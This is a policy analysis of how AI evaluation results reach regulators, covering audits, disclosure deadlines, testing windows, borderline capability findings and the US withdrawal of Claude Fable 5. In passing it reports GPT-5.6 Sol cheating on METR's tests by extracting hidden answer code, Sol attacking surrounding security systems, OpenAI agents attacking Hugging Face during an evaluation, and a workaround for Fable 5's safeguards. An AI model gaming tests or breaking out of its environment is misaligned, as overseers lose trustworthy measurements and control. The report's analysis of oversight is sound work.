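Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both promoted independent evaluation firms as a way to vet their companies' safety practices. These firms have already found important problems, such as the faulty variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI replaced after SecureBio's tests. Specialist firms can hire faster and pay better than a government agency, and they keep publishing when White House policy changes.

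Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, but MeriTalk reports that he accepts they can help developers assess their models. His American AI Security Act would require an NSA review before release and again after any substantial modification, which could catch improvements like the one in Mythos Preview between April and May.

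An auditor without a security clearance can't use the government's classified benchmark or learn what intelligence agencies know about the methods of foreign hackers or weapons programmes. But many checks don't require a clearance, such as confirming which version a company tested, counting the refusals, or rerunning the Chrome test with a higher token limit. And a finding that only people with clearances may read is of little help to a hospital or a state regulator. A government could have the NSA assess classified threats and have auditors confirm that the published tests happened as the company described them.

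The Center's small budget also limits the government's capacity. The computing power for these tests is affordable, but skilled testers are scarce, and the companies, auditors and agencies are all competing to hire them.

Companies' control over access may be a bigger weakness than either of those. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. An auditor who expects to lose the contract after a harsh finding has a reason to soften it. Financial auditors face the same pressure, and the usual remedies are to let someone other than the company choose the auditor and to make dismissals public.

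Choosing at random which results to check would make a small staff more effective. If an agency gave each release a one-in-five chance of being audited, and made the selection after the developer had published its results, a company that misdescribed its tests every time would have a 67% chance of being caught at least once in five releases. The company would have to keep the tested version and its logs for every release, since it could not know in advance which ones the auditors would request.

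## Whether results arrive in time to act

An audit that starts after a developer has published its results can correct errors in them, but by then people may have been using the model for weeks. Officials who want to require protections or warn hospitals before a release need the results earlier, and no law now in force guarantees this.

### GPT-6 Astra from test to release

Developers test a model several times during training. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to run quick tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. If the full assessment finds too much risk, the developer adds protections and assesses the model again. Developers usually publish the system card after all of these steps.

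OpenAI published enough dates to follow GPT-6 Astra through most of this process.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ran internal tests that showed a large advance in hacking ability | Nothing |
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out its Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Nothing |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | The conclusion, without scores |
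| 18 August | Still called the evidence "preliminary" | Little more |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating | The verdict and a few scores |
| 3 September | Began the release | The details it had held back for the system card |

The 18 August entry comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the release date from AFP. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because OpenAI chose to speak early, officials had 27 days' notice that Astra might be dangerous. The public confirmation came two days before the release.

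During those weeks, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI's published hacking scores describe Astra as approved security professionals would use it, not the default product. An official reading them on 1 September would not have learned what an ordinary customer could get Astra to do.

OpenAI needed some of the time to build a better test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training and built a new version from 20 Chrome flaws. The latest of these flaws became public in August, so OpenAI could not have finished the test before then. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was already reporting them on 1 September to the software's maintainers, who could then start on a repair before the release.

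### When each document is due

The deadlines in the table come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the EU Code, and two legal summaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* covers New York, and LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* quotes the US order of 2 June.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Deadline | Guaranteed notice before release |
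|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public report summarising its risk assessments | Before or at the same time as release | None |
| California, SB 53 | Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public report | Before or at the same time as release | None |
| EU Code | Safety framework | Final two weeks before the model goes on the market, and with the AI Office within five business days of that | About a week, without the model's results |
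| EU Code | Model Report, with test results | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later | None |
| US executive order (voluntary) | Access to the model itself | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | None |

California's deadline depends on what counts as a release. SB 53 excludes giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it, so SecureBio's tests would not trigger the deadline. A limited release to partners probably would, because they use the model for their own work. The report would then be due when the first partners got access, and officials could read it before the developer decided on a wider release.

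The quarterly summaries could also arrive before a release, but only by chance. If OpenAI had sent one at the end of July, it would not have had to report its 6 August finding until the end of October, eight weeks after Astra's release. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, but an alarming test score does not count as an incident.

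In the EU, the test results that officials most need can arrive late. If the AI Office thinks a provider is acting in good faith, the provider may first send an interim report, which must give the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and explain how it decided to go ahead. The results, and at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test, can follow up to three weeks later. The public could therefore already be using the model while the AI Office has only the provider's justification and no evidence to check it against. The Code is stricter about changes to a model already on sale, because the provider must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

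Only the US order gives officials a period for testing before release, and developers can decline to take part. The period is at most 30 days, so a developer could offer only three. The EU Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days (28 calendar days) for most tests, so even the full 30 days would leave officials two days to decide what to do. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Fourteen days would cover half the testing, while 90 would leave time to test, let the developer fix a fault and test again.

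The review also covers only models above the classified threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Someone has to establish that a model qualifies before the 30 days can begin. The 30-day review in Gottheimer's bill would be compulsory.

The US government has gained time in other ways. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, no US government had made such a request before a release. CNBC later reported that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, also need government approval. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree, according to The Next Web's *The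 White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Companies may find such requests hard to refuse, so officials can sometimes get more time than the order promises. A state attorney general or the European Commission can't count on companies to agree to similar requests.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after once allowing months. The public evidence from 2026 is better in some cases, but developers rarely give an exact number of days.

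Outside testers probably had at most 18 working days to check Astra's cyber rating, slightly fewer than the Code's 20. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model, and released it 18 working days later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may have had less time. In early September a British government spokesperson said the institute had tested Astra "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, though the work may have started earlier.

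Testing before a release can catch a serious fault in time, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra did. But some tests take more than a few weeks. The uplift trial described earlier needed about 400 volunteers. If each spent five working days in the laboratory and there was room for 40 people at a time, the trial would take ten weeks. Regulators who want this kind of evidence would have to start testing an earlier checkpoint, then confirm that later training had not changed the result.

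Providers also need time to find outside testers. The Code of Practice lets a provider go ahead without them if nobody qualified comes forward, and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. If the tests took another 20 business days, the provider would have to start looking eight weeks before release. A provider that started later could end up with no outside testers, although it would then have to treat their absence as extra uncertainty about the risk.

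### The UK institute loses early access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times was first to report this, and ITPro notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. Similar US bodies did get access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

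Anthropic did not explain why it skipped the UK's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that US laboratories were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the older Mythos 5 at about the same time.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The companies had not confirmed the request when ITPro published its story. AISI had tested Astra before its release weeks earlier, so if the policy already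 existed, it allowed British testing at least once.

The United States has a reasonable security argument for going first, since each extra organisation that holds an unreleased model gives thieves another place to steal it from. But testing in sequence takes longer. If American agencies used 30 days and AISI then used 20 business days, the developer would wait about eight weeks, which is most of the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company under competitive pressure would probably shorten or skip the British tests.

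Other countries would lose more than Britain if only American agencies tested models before release. Britain's AISI publishes much of what it finds, while its American counterpart has stopped publishing, so a hospital in Canada or a regulator in Australia would have to rely on the developer's account.

### Whether officials can act after the release

A late result can still be useful if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can switch off access for everyone at once. Companies can withdraw a model after release, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June, three days after its release, under a US directive. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes the dispute over access that followed.

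Late results do more harm when damage builds up quickly. In the earlier example, blocking the release cost $1 billion and prevented $10 billion of damage if the model was dangerous, so it broke even at a 10% probability of danger. Suppose that damage builds up evenly over 20 weeks. If the test results arrive three weeks after the release and officials take another week to decide, a fifth of the damage has already happened. Withdrawing the model then prevents only $8 billion, and the break-even probability rises to 12.5%. It would rise further if businesses had come to depend on the model, because they would lose more from a withdrawal than from a delayed release.

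Withdrawing a model may prevent less harm in biology, because someone who has already received good advice on making a weapon keeps that advice after the model is gone.

An evaluation result comes too late for a regulator to act on once the developer has published the model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, so an order to withdraw it would prevent almost nothing and would not be justified even if officials were certain the model was dangerous. An order also would not stop thieves who had stolen a closed model's weights. For open models, officials need the result before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it.

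According to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, officials told leading AI companies that the government would review closed models but not open ones. The strongest models are closed, which may explain the choice, but closed models are also the ones for which a late result is still useful.

Officials can rely on withdrawing a model only if the developer still controls it, they have the legal power to order its withdrawal, and the evaluation results arrive within weeks. The European Commission has that power, but a full Model Report reaches it after a three-week delay. California gets a summary on release day but can't order a model off the market under SB 53.

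### Whether the previous model can give the warning

Officials could also gain time by using one model's results to forecast the next model's. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions imposed just before a release neither control nor slow frontier development. Officials who want to influence what a company trains next would need such a forecast.

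OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could have provided an early warning. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, and by 25 June the government was worried enough to request a limited release. That was ten weeks before Astra's release, far more notice than any of the laws guarantee. A bank that started repairing its software in June would have been better prepared in September, even if it had never heard of Astra.

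The results for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a poor guide to how Astra behaved. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a test of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that safeguard results carry over from one model to the next less well than capability results, because a developer can retrain a model's behaviour between versions.

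Capability forecasts have been too low. AISI first estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks doubled about every eight months, and it had shortened that estimate to about 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. Over six months, the time horizon would grow 1.7-fold at the slower rate and 2.4-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether this was a one-time jump. Such forecasts are a better basis for warning defenders than for banning a model that does not exist yet.

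The EU Code lets a developer rely on an earlier model's assessment when a new model is "similarly safe or safer". The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This could save time when a developer releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed, but a clearly stronger successor, the case that worries officials, would still need its own assessment.

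The Code of Practice requires forecasts for stronger models. In its safety framework, a provider must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached, and give its reasons. Its Model Report must describe the methods it plans to use over the next six months and how its future models may differ. A provider that wants to avoid alarming officials could give a late date. But after several releases, the AI Office could compare those dates with what happened and question a company earlier if its models kept arriving ahead of its forecasts.

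## Who decides when a finding is borderline

Officials who receive a result in time may still be unsure which side of a threshold the model is on. Experts sometimes reach opposite conclusions from the same borderline finding. The outcome then depends on who decides, and on whether that person wants proof that the model is dangerous or proof that it is not.

### A laboratory trial of novices

The most direct public evidence on whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology comes from an eight-week experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the strongest models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in summer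 2025, without safety classifiers. Participants were not taught the techniques. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

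One reader can conclude that the models made no difference. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, which researchers register in advance so that they can't pick a more exciting one afterwards. The participants' opinions also support this conclusion. Those who had the models found them less helpful as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

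Another reader would object that nine successes are too few to compare. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The partial results also favoured the AI group. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the stage. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

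Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from AI making people about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

Under the invented pass mark from earlier, a model counts as dangerous if people succeed at least twice as often with it. The interval contains both 1 and 2, so the trial neither shows that the models helped nor rules out that they at least doubled success. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that they at least doubled it is about 13%. An official who would block a model at a 10% chance of danger would act on that, and one who would block it at 25% would not, even if they agreed on every number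 in the paper.

The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the registered measure, because the researchers adopted it after seeing how few people finished. But the other versions of the statistical model they tried gave broadly similar pooled results.

The trial's limitations don't settle the matter, because some suggest it overstated what novices could do with AI and others suggest it understated this. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than the real ones, so a novice working alone would probably do worse. But they had only four hours of training in how to use the models, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and the models are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The finding that holds up best is that models that beat experts on written biology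 questions helped novices much less in the lab.

### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

The novice trial concerns CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, while the next case concerns CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but was "near the border", and said this judgment was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

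The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair Mythos 5 and 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

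Anthropic also had evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything that reviewers thought was new. It carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them, and it gave optimistic timelines that reviewers made it take back. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test any of the designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know which would have worked.

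The crop exercise seems less decisive on closer examination. Even if the model had made generalists and specialists exactly equal, generalists would have had a one-in-five chance of taking both of the top two places. Every pair had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The graders' average estimate of 72.5 days can't be compared with the 15 days that graders gave for Mythos 5.2 in November, because they were judging different tasks. The later model wasn't weaker. A threshold stated in working days saved would therefore mean little unless the task stayed the same.

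To meet CB-2, a model has to let a well-resourced team do the whole job, from design to deployment, that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 might already replace such a specialist "in a few areas", and that it could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances. Much of the disagreement is about whether the model must replace the specialist at every step. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but a reader who thinks that replacing the specialist at the hardest step is enough would say that it had.

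Anthropic's staff wrote up the evidence, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final determination. Although the finding was "below" the threshold, the company added classifiers that block Fable 5's users from advanced biology and offered unrestricted access only to vetted users. It also conceded that a well-resourced state that tried hard enough could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it.

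### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Readers can disagree over a scoring rule as much as they did over the meaning of a word in the Mythos 5 case. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it tried to measure the model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

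METR got a different time horizon for each way of scoring those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A small invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a score. A model tries ten tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester drops the four tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Some of Sol's cheating was on the longest tasks, so leaving out those attempts removed the data METR needed most to assess a strong model.

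Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while at 270 hours, it can do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A regulator that had set a threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, would have found Sol below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

Which method is right depends on the danger. Somebody who wants to know whether Sol could automate AI research should count cheating as failure, because a laboratory needs correct work. But in July, a few weeks after METR published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. For somebody worried about that kind of harm, breaking into the test is an example of the dangerous ability. Scoring it as a failure hides that ability, so no single number can serve both purposes.

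METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment seems sensible, but an official should know that this outside assessment relied partly on the company's own figures.

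### OpenAI's two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed that it could not yet rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and later resolved that doubt. On 7 August, while the doubt remained, it paused some internal work. It also tightened security around the model and monitored all of the model's work as an agent. Axios reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI was therefore treating a possible Critical model much as it would treat a confirmed one.

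OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, based partly on work in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

This verdict is still open to some argument. One of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical is by building working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that Astra could do this across many well-protected systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But the expert tests that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular later found that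 even the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra could not attack a fully protected target. A sceptic could say that "many" was still unproven, though the results on two important hardened systems are a good reason to act without waiting for more.

The weaker finding, "cannot rule out", came with a pause, while the stronger one came two days before the release, so the labels alone would have been misleading about what was happening. OpenAI's framework allowed the release because the company can release a Critical model once it believes safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. By September, OpenAI was surer of the danger but also had better protections. An official who wanted to influence the outcome would have needed to act on the August finding.

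### Precautionary classification

In August OpenAI made a precautionary classification, treating a model as above a threshold because it could not show that the model was below it. The practice started with biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user, as High in biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

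OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but still promised to use its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date" (Fortune, 2026). By June the exception had become routine for Anthropic, which said that Mythos 5's general strength would put it in CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

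There is a good case for adding safeguards before a dangerous capability is proven. The novice trial took eight weeks in a laboratory and still couldn't exclude a doubling, so a developer that waited for proof would often release the model unprotected in the meantime. Unnecessary safeguards also do limited harm, though OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

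If companies can label unclear results either way, a regulator can't treat "above the threshold" as a measurement. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, tests clearly place 10 above a threshold and 40 below it. The other 50 are unclear, and a company could label any of them "above" or "below", although only 10 are in fact above.

| Company's rule | Models it calls "above" | Chance that an "above" model really is | Chance that a "below" model is really above |
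|---|---|---|---|
| Above unless shown to be below | 60 | 33% | 0% |
| Above only if shown to be above | 10 | 100% | 11% |

Under the precautionary rule, officials can trust a verdict of "below", but two out of three models called "above" are harmless. Test scores usually work the other way, with a success being more reliable than a failure. Under the other rule, every model called "above" is dangerous, but so is one in nine of those called "below". An official who would block a release at a 10% chance of danger would then block all 100 models, so the company's verdict would be useless to him.

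Officials would do better with three labels: shown to be above the threshold, shown to be below it, and unclear. In this example an unclear model has a 20% chance of being above, which is far enough from both 0% and 100% to call for its own response. OpenAI in effect used two of these labels for Astra, first "cannot rule out" and then "meets". Companies could use all three in every system card without running extra tests.

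Precaution also weakens the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic explained that it may analyse this question less closely when it already has the necessary protections in place, because the answer matters less to its overall view of the risk. That makes sense for the company, which would do the same thing either way, but a hospital or a foreign government has no control over those protections and would like to know what someone could do with the model if they failed. If every new model inherits the label from the last one, officials also can't use the label to see when the danger has grown.

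### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's precautionary label for GPT-5.3-Codex soon led to a dispute over what OpenAI then had to do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

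The group argued that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity, to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in stand-in tests, that OpenAI's internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

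Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks of autonomous work. It argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the company handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but assumed that it was, which brought in protections that OpenAI was ready to provide. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but there it assumed that the model fell short, which spared it from providing more protections. This does not show bad faith, but a developer that may choose its assumption separately for each question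 can usually reach the verdict that suits it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint is publicly known. The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI over it because, under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a company for noncompliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

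Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate oversight and failing to follow its own internal policies. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Politico had reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

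Neither of the older laws requires a judge to decide which side of a capability threshold a model was on. That makes the case easier to bring, but it also means developers would not learn from a win for Bonta how to treat the next borderline model.

### Four ways to settle a borderline case

At present the developer decides. It knows the model best and can move quickly, as OpenAI did when it announced its finding about Astra the morning after reaching it. OpenAI also delayed its own product, so developers don't always choose the verdict that suits them. But at OpenAI a group of the company's own leaders advises on safeguards, and at Anthropic a company officer makes the final decision. When a rule's wording is unclear, the company that wrote it also interprets it, and has a commercial interest in the result.

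A regulator could decide instead. It would answer to courts and legislators, and it could weigh harm to people who are not the company's customers. It would need to see the evidence, which can be difficult. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, and he says in his complaint that the company responded mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Regulators also have biases. An agency that expects blame for a disaster but not for a delayed product will tend to call close cases dangerous, and one whose government wants the industry to grow will tend to call them safe.

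An independent panel would have less at stake than either, but METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far current arrangements are from independence. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

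Hong and colleagues' trial offers a better model for a panel. Neither the staff who judged the samples nor the committee of three that decided who had followed the study closely enough to count in one of the analyses knew which participants had used AI. Two funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Panel members could likewise judge evaluation results without knowing which company had made the model.

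A panel should also publish each member's estimate, not only a vote. If five members put the chance that a model is dangerous at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 60%, four are below a 10% threshold and would vote to allow the release, but the average is 16%, which is above the threshold. Officials would want to know why the fifth member is so worried before deciding which figure to use.

The last way is to fix the burden of proof in advance, so that everybody knows how an unclear result will count. The table applies two possible burdens to the cases above. The lines for the first and third rows are invented.

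| Case | If the developer must show "below" | If the regulator must show "above" |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models and novices, line at twice the success rate | Above | Below |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Probably above | Below |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, line at 40 hours | Above | Below |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Probably above | Below |
| Astra on 7 August, Critical | Above | Below |
| Astra on 1 September, Critical | Above | Above, unless "many" needs more than two examples |

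The two burdens would normally lead to the same verdict only in the last row. In the other rows, the verdict depends on which burden applies, so legislators who don't specify one leave the decision to whoever reads the evidence first.

Under the break-even rule, who bears the burden of proof should depend on the response. The developer should have to show that a model is below the threshold when the response is mild, such as keeping a classifier switched on. Before keeping a model off the market for months, the regulator should have to show that it is above the threshold, unless the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of it justifies the delay.

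Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to run larger and better tests, as in the hypothetical rule for cyberattacks, but the burden can be very heavy. If 6.6% of novices can complete the core tasks without AI and a model adds nothing, the developer would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out that the model doubles that rate. That is more than 700 people in total, while the largest trial so far had 153. Easier tasks, which more people finish, would reduce the number needed but resemble the real danger less.

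Assigning a burden of proof about the model would not have fully settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI's rule meant. In contract law, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. If SB 53 worked the same way, OpenAI would have had to provide the extra safeguards or amend its framework before the release, and companies would have a reason to write clearer thresholds.

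## What the US government acted on when it restricted Claude Fable 5

The US government had no public threshold and no settled burden of proof when it made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The case is the best test so far of whether published evaluation results affect such decisions.

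### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and met no objection. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

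*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. He mentioned it during a call about something else, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of all the strongest models, including those of other companies. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the workaround. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

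Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 pm, mentioned an unspecified "national security threat" and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. Amodei then argued his case in three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting.

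The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 pm. Lutnick's directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever located. The law firm Steptoe explains that under export law, giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered customers in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

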